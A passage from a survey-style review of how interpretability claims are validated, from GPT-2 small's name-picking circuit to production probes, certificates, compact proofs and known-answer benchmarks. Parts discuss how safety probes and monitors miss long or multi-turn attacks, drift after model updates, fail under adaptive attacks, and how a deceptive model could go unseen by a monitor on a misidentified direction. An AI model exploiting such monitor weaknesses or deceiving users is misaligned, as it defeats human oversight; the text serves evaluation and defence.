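In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied a behaviour that GPT-2 small had learned from ordinary text. They used 15 templates to generate 100,000 sentences like the one about Mary and John. The model gave the right name a higher score than the other name in 99.3% of them, and the average difference across all the sentences was 3.56.

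The team worked backwards from the output using path patching, a form of activation patching that changes what a head sends to one chosen later component and leaves its other outputs unchanged. Three heads late in the network directly raised the score of the right name. They attended mostly to that name, and the team checked separately that they copy whatever name they attend to. Four earlier heads shift the attention of these three away from the repeated name, and those four depend on other heads that detect the repetition.

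The finished circuit has 26 heads in seven groups, two of which were unexpected. One is a pair of heads that makes the correct name less likely, perhaps to limit the penalty when the model is wrong. The other is a set of eight backup heads, which took over when the team removed all three name-copying heads, so the score fell by only 5%.

To test whether the circuit was sufficient, the team replaced the other heads' activations with averages from sentences containing three unrelated names. The circuit scored within 0.46 of the whole model, recovering 87% of its score. But a smaller circuit without the backup heads and the opposing pair did about as well, so the team could not conclude from the 87% that it had found every part of the circuit.

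Wang and colleagues added a harder test for this reason. They removed the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model, and checked whether the two still scored alike. The scores stayed close when the team chose the heads at random or by group, but a search for the worst case found sets of heads whose removal made the scores differ by up to 3.09, which is 87% of the model's original score. The model evidently had other ways to find the name that the circuit did not include.

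The team also left every MLP running, so "the circuit alone" means 26 heads and all the MLPs. Removing all the MLPs after the first layer stops the model from doing the task.

### Later tests of the same circuit

Miller and colleagues scored the circuit again with small changes to the method:

| Change to the original test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections between components instead of whole heads | Much higher, with a median well above 100% |
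| Use activations from single sentences instead of averages | Lower, though clearly so only for whole heads |
| Ablate at every word, ignoring the positions the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Take the average over more sentences | Higher |
| Work out the percentage for each sentence before averaging | Much higher |

The result for connections is the most awkward, because Wang and colleagues defined their circuit as a set of connections, and the score is too high for the circuit to count as a faithful copy of the model. Scores also varied widely around the average. The middle half of the sentences spanned as much as 50 percentage points, and a few sentences scored tens of thousands of percent, probably because the whole model hardly prefers either name in those sentences, so the formula divides by a number close to zero.

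Miller and colleagues compared seven published studies and found that no two used the same method. They argue that there is often no single correct method, because the choice of ablation partly defines the task. Their example is a tiny hand-built network that computes what fraction of the characters so far are x's. One of its connections carries only the positions of the characters. Replacing that signal with zeros breaks the network, but replacing it with the signal from another text changes nothing, because the positions are the same in every text. Whether the connection belongs to the circuit therefore depends on the reference value.

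Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) wrote formal tests in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*. In the strictest version, a circuit has to meet three conditions:

- The circuit and the whole model are about equally likely to outperform each other on a random prompt.
- Once the circuit is gone, what remains performs in a way that is statistically independent of the whole model's performance.
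- Removing any connection in the circuit matters more than removing a connection added at random.

Two circuits that programmers had built into networks by hand met all three. The name-picking circuit met none.

This is weaker evidence against the circuit than it sounds. Shi and colleagues' test of equal performance counted how often the circuit beat the model and ignored the margin, so a circuit that trails by 1% on every prompt would fail. They also ran less strict tests against 100 random circuits. The name-picking circuit reproduced the model better than random circuits that contained 90% of the model's connections, and removing it did more damage than removing random circuits of the same size. The circuit is clearly not an arbitrary set of heads, though about 20% of its connections were dispensable.

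They also found, strangely, that removing every connection in the model did less damage than removing only those in the circuit. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) found the same with whole heads and explained why. Across 1,000 pairs of prompts, ablating the circuit's 26 heads lowered the score by 4.75 on average, enough to make the wrong name more likely than the right one. Ablating all 144 heads lowered it by 3.68. The other 118 heads raise the score while the circuit is intact, and ablating them then lowers it by 1.44. Once the circuit is ablated, they make the wrong name more likely, so ablating them as well raises the score by 1.08.

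In other words, a head has no fixed contribution, because its effect depends on what the other heads are doing. For a single head, the team writes this as

loss from taking it out = gain from putting it in + interaction

Researchers measure the loss by patching the head's corrupted activation into a run on the original sentence, and the gain by patching its original activation into a run on the corrupted one. For one of the three name-copying heads, the gain was 2.575 and the loss only 0.294, so the interaction was −2.281. Restoring this head has a large effect, but removing it has little effect because the rest of the network compensates. The heads that detect the repeated name show the opposite pattern. Removing them from a working model affects its output, but patching them into a run on a sentence without a repeated name does almost nothing.

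Either experiment alone therefore misses part of the circuit. In GPT-2 medium, the two experiments' rankings of heads had a correlation of 0.15, where 1 would mean identical rankings. In GPT-2 small, the correlation was 0.51. It rose to 0.92 when the corrupted sentence only swapped the two names, but in that case a ranking based on removing heads missed all four heads of one group in the circuit. Vaidyanathan and colleagues conclude that only a search through combinations of heads is sure to account for every interaction. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and about 10^43 possible sets of heads.

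### The dispute over subspaces

Researchers often patch a direction within the activations instead of a whole head or layer. Distributed alignment search finds the direction by optimising an alignment map, here a rotation, until the network's answers after each patch match those of a proposed algorithm.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda warned in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) that the optimiser may find a direction the network doesn't use. For example, an MLP might contain one number that varies with the prompt but doesn't affect the output, and another that would affect the output but is zero on all the prompts tested. Suppose the two values are (+1, 0) on one prompt and (−1, 0) on another. Patching both values from the second prompt into the first gives (−1, 0), and the output stays the same. Patching only the component along the diagonal (1, 1) subtracts 1 from each value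 and gives (0, −1). The output changes because the second value is no longer zero.

The answer changed through a pathway that was inactive before the researchers intervened, even though the experiment looks like a success. The false gender feature that Sutter and colleagues constructed arises in a similar way. An optimiser set up to change the answer tends to find such directions wherever they exist.

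The natural check on a suspect direction is to patch the whole component as well. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) quotes figures from the task with Mary and John. Patching the suspect direction in one MLP cut the preference for the right name by 46.7%, while patching the entire MLP raised it by 8%. If the MLP carried the information, replacing all of it should have had at least a comparable effect to patching the one direction.

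Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom developed distributed alignment search, disagree in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that even intuitive and desirable explanations can meet the technical definition of an illusion, so the test can reject explanations that Makelov and colleagues themselves accept. They attribute the illusions seen in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

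The later figures give some support to both sides. *Whose Effect Is It?* notes that the direction Makelov and colleagues regard as genuine also had a larger effect than patching the whole component at the same place. A mismatch with the whole component is therefore a reason for further tests, but it can't settle alone whether a direction is genuine. The reply doesn't remove the problem for safety work, though. A developer may find a direction that controls deception when patched and then monitor it in ordinary use. If the direction works only through a dormant pathway, the monitor will detect nothing relevant while the model deceives its users.

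### Statistical guarantees

Since 2024, several researchers have tried to put intervention results on a firmer footing. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, start from the observation that most tests compare only final outputs. They treat an explanation as a program whose steps correspond to successive parts of the network. One function translates activations into the program's symbols, and another translates symbols back into activations. The program must then satisfy four axioms on all but a small share ε of inputs:

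| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | After any number of steps from the start, the program's state matches the network's translated state |
| Component equivalence | Each step gives the right result when it starts from the network's own state |
| Prefix replaceability | Replacing the first part of the network with the program, up to any step, leaves the output unchanged |
| Component replaceability | Replacing any one part of the network with its step leaves the output unchanged |

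The axioms about prefixes are there because errors build up across steps. If each of ten steps is wrong on 2% of inputs, and the errors are independent, at least one step is wrong on about 18% of inputs.

One team trained a small transformer to decide whether ten logical conditions on five yes-or-no variables can all hold at once. It then compared two explanations of the neurons that test the possible combinations. The simpler explanation disagreed with the neurons' states on up to 31% of inputs, and the more detailed one on up to 18%. Yet the simpler explanation mispredicted the network's final answer on at most 0.3% of inputs, compared with at most 1.3% for the detailed one. Comparing only outputs would therefore have favored the explanation that describes the neurons less accurately.

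Palumbo and colleagues also retested the modular addition claim, for which Nanda and colleagues had not checked how errors build up from step to step. They found no mismatch, which puts ε at no more than 0.000335 with 95% confidence. But they had counted two internal states as equal if they led to the same results later. When they instead rounded the values at the middle step to one decimal place, ε was 1, the worst possible value. The explanation predicts the network's answers almost perfectly but its exact internal values poorly, so it is good enough only for someone who just needs the answers.

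Asiaee (2026) deals with sampling error in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*. Researchers often watch their results come in and stop when the score looks good, which makes an ordinary confidence interval too optimistic. Asiaee has them declare beforehand which inputs and which interventions the claim covers, and use a score between 0 and 1. If they fix the number of tests n in advance, the average score is accurate to within

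margin = √(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

where δ is the accepted risk of error. For a risk of 5% and 2,000 tests, the margin is 0.03. To stay valid however often the researchers look, the simplest version of the method needs a margin of 0.07. A more refined version, which takes advantage of scores that vary little, brought this down to about 0.005 on name-picking circuits in GPT-2 small. Researchers can also concentrate on interventions that seem likely to fail, as long as they give those results less weight in the average.

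With the refined version, Asiaee certified that a 13-head circuit recovers at least 95% of the model's preference after 357 tests, and that a three-head circuit recovers at least 90% after 110. Both certificates can be correct, but we can't determine from either which heads make up the mechanism. The score also counts any recovery above 100% as 100%, which would hide the overshoot that Miller and colleagues found.

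The certificate covers only the declared interventions. One simplified version of a network that recognises handwritten digits matched the original on 99% of tests when researchers swapped each unit with a probability of 10%, and on 69% when the probability was 50%. Asiaee says the method reliably estimates the chosen score but can't show that the score captures the true mechanism.

Bugaud's *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* proposes a procedure called Predict-Intervene-Validate. Before generating the test data, researchers register a prediction that follows from the proposed mechanism, and then check it on networks they haven't examined. Next, they intervene with controls and vary the strength of the intervention to see whether the effect grows with it. Finally, without adjusting any settings, they test whether the claim holds under new conditions.

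Bugaud tested a claim about a mechanism in small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time. On 300 new networks, 97.8% of the positive predictions were correct, and they identified 92% of the real cases. Interventions broke the mechanism in all 393 attempts, and the claim held in all 160 tests at 12.5 times the original scale. Bugaud had registered thresholds in advance, and 13 of the 15 candidate hypotheses failed them. Without registration, a reader might have seen only the two that passed.

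The first stage resembles the blind predictions that Oberkampf and colleagues expect at their highest level of validation. This stage is harder to apply to a frontier model, because training 300 of them is not feasible. But a developer can still register predictions about new prompts or about the model's next version.

### From an effect to an explanation

Better statistics make a measured effect more trustworthy but don't show what a component computes. To test that, researchers need a prediction that depends on the proposed operation. Wang and colleagues predicted that if GPT-2 small finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, it should make more mistakes on a passage that repeats both names. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John gives something away, the model rated the wrong name as more likely 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence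 mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4%, so merely adding a sentence did not cause the errors.

This is better evidence about what the heads do than the 87% score, though Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have found such passages without knowing the circuit. Some of the heads also responded to these passages in ways the original analysis does not cover.

A well-controlled intervention establishes that changing certain activations in a stated way on stated prompts changes the output by a measured amount. But a different algorithm may predict the same amount, as happened with the XOR networks, and the network may rely on other heads for other prompts.

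Other components can take over from disabled ones, as the backup heads in GPT-2 small do, so a developer who disables a dangerous circuit has to test for the behaviour again.

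## Evidence about inputs that were not tested

Researchers may test an explanation on thousands of prompts, but the model it describes may answer millions a day. The explanation can hold on average for prompts like the tested ones and fail on different kinds of prompts, such as much longer ones. It can also hold for almost every prompt and fail on the one that an attacker finds. Researchers therefore need separate evidence for the average, for different kinds of prompts, and for the worst case.

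### What a clean sample establishes

Suppose researchers draw n prompts independently from those a model receives, and the explanation predicts the model's behaviour correctly on all of them. If the explanation really fails on a share p of prompts, the chance of seeing no failures is

(1 − p)^n

If the failure rate is 0.1%, the chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 prompts is about 5%. Seeing no failures in 3,000 tests therefore puts the failure rate below about 0.1%, with 95% confidence. For n tests without a failure, the upper bound is roughly 3/n.

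At ten million queries a day, a failure rate of 0.1% would mean 10,000 failures a day. The real number may be far lower, or zero, but 3,000 tests can't establish that. Researchers would need about 30 million tests without a failure to bring the bound down to one failure a day. A single failure among the original 3,000 would raise the bound to about 0.16%.

The bound is also weaker for any one topic. If only 30 of the 3,000 prompts concerned weapons, the bound for those prompts alone is nearly 10%. The bound holds only if the tests are independent. Researchers often generate thousands of sentences from a few templates, as Wang and colleagues did for the name-picking circuit. If the explanation's failures depend on the sentence pattern, filling 15 templates with many different names amounts to little more than 15 tests.

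Like He and colleagues' certificates, the bound covers only the population the researchers sampled, so it does not apply to prompts from another range or prompts that an adversary chooses.

### Simplified models on unfamiliar inputs

*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) tests what happens to an explanation when the inputs change. The researchers trained small two-layer transformers on strings of nested brackets, with 20 bracket types nested up to ten deep. The model had to predict the closing bracket for pairs that opened at least ten positions earlier. They then simplified the vectors that the second layer uses to decide where to attend, either keeping only their components along a few directions or replacing each vector with the nearest of a few typical ones. Researchers commonly use such simplifications to see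 what an attention head is doing.

A simplified version of the model with only four directions made nearly the same predictions as the original on new strings with familiar patterns of opening and closing. On unfamiliar patterns, it often disagreed with the original, which was still almost perfect. Someone who relied on the simplified version would have underestimated the model's accuracy on unfamiliar patterns.

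Another simplification made the opposite error. It forced each token to attend to a single earlier token, and it matched the original model except on strings nested more deeply than those in training. On those strings, the original was right about 75% of the time, and the simplified version did slightly better. This kind of error is worse for safety because it makes a model look more reliable than it is.

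The team found similar gaps when it tested larger models, trained to complete Java code, on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The gaps were larger when the model had to use one particular feature precisely, as in matching brackets, than when several nearby clues suggested the answer. These models are still small, and the experiments simplify only part of each network. But the results show that agreement on held-out data of the same kind does not establish agreement on other kinds of data, even when the original model handles them well.

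### Circuits that change while the mechanism stays the same

The opposite mistake is to conclude that a mechanism has changed because the circuit looks different. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) kept the task the same but varied how common the prompt's tokens were, using four frequency bands and a mixed control. The model saw a sequence such as A B C D, later saw A B C again, and had to continue with D. The team ran an automatic circuit search three times for each of these five conditions in each of five Pythia models, which produced 75 circuits.

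Circuits differed between bands and were larger for rare tokens, but connections found in only one band's circuit also helped on the other bands. In every model except the smallest, a core of connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping activations between bands also worked. Repeated searches within a single band also produced different circuits, so the search itself caused much of the variation.

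Such a result could also mean that the tests were too crude to detect a real difference. The team therefore trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and confirmed by ablation that the rules used different components. The same tests detected the difference in these models.

A changed list of components is therefore weak evidence that an explanation has stopped working. Researchers should take the circuit they found on one range of inputs and run it on another, keeping only the connections in the circuit. When Makou and colleagues kept every outgoing connection from the circuit's components, as many studies do, accuracy rose by up to 85 percentage points, which hid the differences altogether.

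### Probes in production

The most practical measurements of this kind concern probes, because developers already use them to monitor released models. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in the activations of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained most of the probes only on short prompts and then tested them on long ones, which could run to about a million tokens:

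| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Redesigned probe, trained on short prompts | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |

An evaluator who saw only the first column would have thought the four probes roughly equal. Training on long prompts fixed the attention probe but made training 22 times as expensive. The redesigned probe, which combines the scores of individual tokens differently, did nearly as well without the added expense, but it still missed 26% of attacks spread over several conversation turns. Another design missed no long attacks but flagged 82% of long harmless prompts, so a report on coverage needs to include both missed attacks and false alarms.

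A model can also change after a probe has been trained on it. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) ran 2,520 tests of frozen probes on two open models after routine updates. Duan called a drop large if the probe's ranking score, on which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, fell by at least 0.05. Quantization, which stores the model's weights less precisely to save memory, caused large drops in 1% to 3% of cases. Fine-tuning, which is further training on specialised data, caused large drops in 43% to 54%. Probes for personal information degraded most often, and probes for whether the model would refuse degraded least. Realigning the new activations with the old ones required no new labels and repaired all 111 degraded cases on which Duan tried it.

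A probe can fail after a model update even if its ranking score stays steady. A developer picks a threshold and flags every prompt that the probe scores above it. If an update adds 2 to every prompt's score, harmful prompts still rank above harmless ones, but many more harmless prompts cross the threshold. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts and then replaced the model with an updated one. The share of harmless prompts flagged at least doubled in eight of their first nine comparisons. In nine further preregistered comparisons, it at least doubled in two and at least halved in one. The two sets used different kinds of update and different prompt formats, so it is unclear why their results differ.

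In the worst case, the share rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The ranking score moved by no more than 0.0058 in any of the cases where the threshold failed, and Duan's criteria would have flagged none of the 18 comparisons. Realignment didn't reliably help either. One version left the false-alarm rate too high or too low by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 cases examined. Setting the threshold again, using stored harmless prompts and the new model, did work.

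A correct alarm rate does not prove that the alarms are useful. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), on monitors for AI agents, cites a critic with a ranking score of 0.94 whose interventions could make an agent less successful. To learn whether a monitor helps, developers have to test the whole procedure, including what happens after an alarm.

### Proofs that cover every input

A language model has far too many possible prompts to test them all, so a sample always leaves some untested. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) recommends addressing this by restricting the inputs to a set with a simple structure. Another approach is to use knowledge of what happens inside the network.

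Gross, Agrawal and colleagues took the second approach in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They trained 151 one-layer transformers, with a single attention head and no MLP, to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. There are 64^4 possible inputs, or about 16.8 million. In their explanation, the head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next lower number, and copies whatever it attends to.

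The team wrote programs that use this explanation to calculate a guaranteed minimum for the model's accuracy. Where the explanation doesn't account for part of the network, the programs assume that part reduces accuracy as much as possible. The guarantee holds even if the explanation is wrong, but a wrong explanation gives a low minimum, perhaps zero.

One proof shows that the model must be right on any sequence if it is right on certain related sequences with at most three different numbers, so only those need checking. More ambitious proofs use the whole explanation:

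| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only the simpler sequences | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the whole explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without one technique for tightening the bound | 2 million | 34.9% |

The models are equally accurate in every row. The guarantee falls as the proofs get shorter because shorter proofs rely more on the explanation, which is not exact. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee was higher for networks that the explanation fitted better. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats compact proofs as a way to measure an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together, however the explanation was produced.

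These are bounds on average accuracy, so a guarantee of 95.3% allows errors on nearly 800,000 of the 16.8 million inputs. An attacker needs to find only one. To exclude such errors, a proof must guarantee 100% accuracy on the inputs that matter.

Later work extended the method to other small networks. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, studied networks that take two rearrangements of five objects and output the result of applying both. Two earlier teams had explained such networks differently, and neither explanation led to a useful bound. A new explanation made it possible to guarantee at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks, in a third of the time needed to try every input. Compact proofs can therefore help researchers choose between rival explanations, which ordinary tests often fail to do. Yip, Agrawal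 and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, interpreted each neuron in the MLP of networks that learn modular addition as the area of one rectangle under a curve, so that the neurons together approximate an integral. They sought a bound that requires computation only in proportion to the number of parameters.

The main obstacle to extending these proofs to larger models is that small errors build up. Gross and colleagues tried approximating each of several matrices separately. The actual errors largely cancelled when the matrices were multiplied, but the researchers had to assume in the proof that the errors reinforced one another, which made the bound useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors cancel, and suggest estimating typical behaviour when a worst-case proof isn't feasible.

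*BlockCert* (2025) shows how the same problem affects a real language model. It replaces parts of TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters, with simpler approximations and bounds the total error by

total error ≤ sum over layers of (error at that layer × the most that each later layer can magnify it)

In a hypothetical network of 20 layers with an error of 0.01 at each, the total error is at most 0.2 if no layer magnifies differences, but the bound rises to over 10,000 if every layer can double them. Nobody can currently prove useful limits on how much the layers of a real transformer magnify differences across all inputs, and the errors used in the formula are measured on a set of test prompts. A computer has checked the theorem, but its conclusion for TinyLlama still assumes that these limits and errors hold, and *BlockCert* disclaims any guarantee for all inputs. Training a network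 so that its layers can't magnify differences tends to reduce accuracy and give weak certificates.

### Certificates for small regions and for circuits

Researchers can prove stronger statements if they cover fewer inputs. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) place a copy of a circuit beside the full network, feed both the same input, and use a verification program to check whether any input in a small region around an image makes their outputs differ by more than a set tolerance. Depending on the dataset, only 9.5% to 46.5% of the circuits they found by ordinary sampling passed. The circuits they built with the verifier all passed and were only slightly larger. Finding one took 3 to 50 minutes, compared with less than a second by sampling. The networks were small image classifiers.

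Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, extended their method to GPT-2 by certifying a narrower claim: that an attention head keeps its strongest attention on the same token when the numbers representing the prompt change slightly. They examined two heads. Although Wang and colleagues had described both as detecting repeated names, for the smallest changes one could be certified on all 60 prompts and the other on only one. Failure to certify a head means only that the method could not rule out a shift in its strongest attention, not that a shift occurs.

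The regions are tiny. The largest changes tested were about 7% of the distance to the nearest different token, and at that size the certificates failed for both heads. Real prompts differ by at least one whole token, so the guarantee doesn't cover even the closest alternative prompt. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) avoids this problem by verifying a circuit that closes quotation marks on every prompt in a declared set of 1,280. To make this possible, the researchers first removed a step from a model the size of GPT-2 and replaced some of its attention heads with short programs, so the result applies to the modified model.

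The title of Anani, Lorenz and colleagues' *Certified Circuits* (2026) could suggest a guarantee about inputs, but the certificate concerns the search for the circuit. If researchers look for a network's "crocodile" circuit using one set of photographs, a few different photographs may give them a different circuit. The method runs the search 1,000 times, each time deleting every example with a fixed probability. It keeps a component only if the searches select it consistently enough. The resulting circuit is then certain, with 99.9% confidence, to stay the same after up to r additions, deletions or substitutions in the dataset, where

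r = log(1.5 − τ) / log(probability of deletion), rounded down

and τ is the share of searches that must agree. The standard settings for images are 0.95 for τ and 0.6 for the deletion probability, which gives r = 1. The circuit is thus guaranteed to survive a change to one photograph. Larger datasets allowed values of r up to 59, and the whole procedure takes only about 2.4 times as long as a single search.

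The certified circuits were also smaller. In GPT-2 small, the certified circuit for picking names needed 58% fewer connections than the uncertified one and was just as accurate. On a collection of photographs that are difficult for image classifiers, the full network was right 7% of the time and its certified circuits 94%. This difference means that the circuits describe the network poorly, as a faithfulness score above 1 would, although Anani and colleagues present it as better generalisation. The test also gave each circuit only photographs of its own class, so a circuit that always answered "crocodile" would have scored 100% on crocodiles.

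These guarantees differ so much in what they cover that the word "certified" means little on its own:

| Work | Network | What the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|
| Gross and colleagues | One-layer transformers | Average accuracy over all 16.8 million inputs |
| Hadad and colleagues | Small image classifiers | Agreement of circuit and network in small regions around chosen images |
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-2 | Where a head attends, for changes smaller than one token |
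| *Towards Verifiable Transformers* | Modified model of GPT-2 size | One circuit on 1,280 listed prompts |
| Anani and colleagues | Image classifiers and GPT-2 small | Which components the search selects after small changes to its data |

### Searching for the worst input

No proof yet covers an unmodified frontier model, so researchers who care about the worst input have to search for it. Internal readouts can fail when someone deliberately tries to defeat them, and Kramár and colleagues report that their improvements did not significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defence. An unsuccessful search is stronger evidence the harder the researchers tried, so a report needs to describe how they searched and how much effort they made.

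The first consideration is who did the search. Insiders know the most but have a stake in the result, as they do when they assess their own simulations. Outsiders need access to the explanation and the model's weights.

The budget should include people's time, the number of queries and the methods used. More effort doesn't always make a stronger test. When Kramár and colleagues generated attacks automatically, an elaborate method that learned from its failures was not significantly better than a single attempt. Zhang and colleagues searched for counterexamples to their own certificates by combining random sampling with repeated optimisation. They found none in 450 combinations of prompt and region size, and reported their search budgets with the results.

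Searchers also have to define a failure before they start. Hadad and colleagues define it as a difference in output above a fixed tolerance, and Shire and Kim define it as a false-alarm rate that has at least doubled or halved. With language models, rewriting a harmful request can make it harmless, and a probe is then correct not to flag it. Kramár and colleagues therefore checked that the model's answer was harmful before counting a miss.

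A search that finds no failures is hard to report well. Researchers can't use the 3/n rule to convert the result into a failure rate, because the inputs they tried were not random draws. They can, however, estimate what share of failures the search would have found by planting some beforehand and counting how many the searchers find. Similarly, Makou and colleagues calculated that their comparison of circuits would usually detect a difference in accuracy of between 1.3 and 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model, but might miss a smaller one.

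An invented example shows how much difference these details make:

| | Hard to interpret | Easier to interpret |
|---|---|---|
| Searchers | "We red-teamed the explanation." | Two outside researchers with the weights and the full explanation |
| Budget | "Extensive testing" | 80 hours of work and two million queries |
| Failure | "No serious problems" | The explanation predicts a refusal and the model complies |
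| Result | "The explanation is robust." | No failures found, though the same search found eight of ten planted ones |

Researchers should also report unsuccessful searches and failed predictions. Shire and Kim published all 137 entries in their registry, 107 of which stated a prediction, and marked the predictions that had failed.

The budget in this example is still small compared with what a released model faces. If 1% of ten million daily queries are attempts to bypass its safeguards, attackers make two million attempts in 20 days.

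## Tests in which the right answer is known

If a circuit for GPT-2 small fails a test, researchers can't look up the true circuit to see whether the method that found it is at fault. They can check the method separately on a network whose mechanism or hidden property they already know. This is a known-answer test, the counterpart of code verification in engineering. The network can be one with a planted circuit, one that has learned nothing, or one trained to hide a behaviour.

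### Networks with a planted circuit

Tracr, a tool from 2023, translates a short program into the weights of a transformer that runs it. Miller and colleagues give the example of a program that computes the fraction of x's in a text. Because Tracr builds the weights from the program, researchers know which heads and MLPs carry out each step. But these networks don't look much like trained ones. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) report in *InterpBench* that most of their weights and activations are zero, and that their features never share dimensions. A method could do well on them by exploiting these oddities.

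InterpBench is a collection of 86 small transformers that look more natural. Of these, 85 run programs that Tracr had translated, and the other runs a simplified version of the name-picking circuit. To plant a circuit, the researchers assign each step of the program to a head or an MLP and train the network towards three goals:

- The network gives the right answers.
- If the researchers copy the activation of a component in the circuit from one input to another, the output changes just as the program's would.
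- If they do the same to a component outside the circuit, the output stays the same.

An earlier training scheme lacked the third goal, and components outside the circuit ended up affecting the output.

Even in these tests, the known answer is slightly uncertain. When Gupta and colleagues replaced activations with averages, only the circuit's components mattered, but when they used zeros, some components outside the circuit mattered too. They suggest that the planted circuits may not be entirely correct, or that zero is an unreliable reference value.

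Most circuit-finding methods give every connection in a network an importance score. To grade a method, researchers check how often a connection in the planted circuit scores higher than one outside it. Suppose the two connections in a circuit score 0.9 and 0.4, and three others score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. There are six ways to pair a connection in the circuit with one outside it, and the one in the circuit scores higher in five of them, so the method's grade is 5/6, or 0.83. A perfect method would get 1, and random scoring would get about 0.5.

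Gupta and colleagues graded five methods on 16 of the networks. One of the best, ACDC, removes connections one at a time and keeps those whose removal changes the output. It clearly beat a rival method that earlier studies could not rank above or below it, partly because those studies relied on circuits found by hand. Another method did poorly. It estimates the effect of each connection from gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes. But the gradients in these networks were unusually small, possibly because the researchers had trained the networks until they performed perfectly, so the method's low grade may reflect how the researchers planted the circuits.

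Researchers can also plant known features in artificial data. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* used 3,200 features that shared 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When all features were equally common, one autoencoder design recovered 99.9% of them, while another recovered three. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, the best design recovered 43%, and every design found mainly the most common ones. This is a bad sign for safety work, because a feature for deception may be rare in an autoencoder's training text.

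### Comparing methods on ordinary networks

Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, MIB, mainly compares methods on four ordinary language models, the largest with 8 billion parameters. The tasks are picking names, arithmetic and two sets of multiple-choice questions. Nobody knows the true circuits in these models, so MIB ranks methods by how closely their circuits reproduce each model's behaviour. Its two public leaderboards score new methods on private test data so that researchers can't tune their methods to it.

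The team also trained one network with a planted name-picking circuit, as in InterpBench. Its first round of results therefore includes both kinds of score for the same methods:

| Method | Agreement with the planted circuit (1 is perfect) | Distance from GPT-2 small's behaviour when picking names (0 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Patch each connection separately | 0.28 | 0.02 |
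| Gradients, averaged over steps between two inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| Gradients, averaged over steps between two activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| Compare components' outputs without intervening | 0.71 | 0.28 |

Patching each connection separately gave the closest match to GPT-2 small's behaviour but did worse than random scores at finding the planted circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples because the method is slow, and that testing connections one at a time may miss their combined effects. One planted network is not enough to judge the method, but the result suggests that a circuit can reproduce behaviour well even when the method that found it is poor at identifying mechanisms.

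MIB also tests whether methods can locate an intermediate result, such as whether to carry a one when adding two-digit numbers. Every method performed at chance in one model and showed only faint signs of success in another. Researchers can't tell from these results whether the methods failed or the models add in some other way, but they would know if they had planted the mechanism themselves.

### Networks with nothing to find

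In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and asked it to judge their emotions. Because a standard analysis tested many locations in the brain without correcting for chance, it reported that some had responded. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem, since many of its methods produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

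In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. For 100 features from each autoencoder, a language model wrote a description of the feature, then used it to judge whether the words marked in a text were the ones that activate the feature. In the largest model, the scores for these judgments were similar for the trained and random versions. As a control, the team also fed the trained model fresh noise in place of every word, and the scores fell nearly to chance.

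A random network scrambles the numbers that represent the word "Paris" in the same way each time, so one of its features can respond reliably to "Paris", and the description "the word Paris" is then accurate. But it describes the text rather than anything the network has learned. Heap and colleagues did find a difference that the description scores had missed. In the later layers, features from trained models responded to a wider variety of words, while those from random models mostly responded to one word or a few.

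According to a commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, several interpretability researchers thought the results were valid but that the automated scoring accounted for part of the similarity. Other tests distinguish trained networks from random ones. Heap and colleagues mention earlier work in which sparse autoencoders extracted much more structure from chess games when the transformer had been trained.

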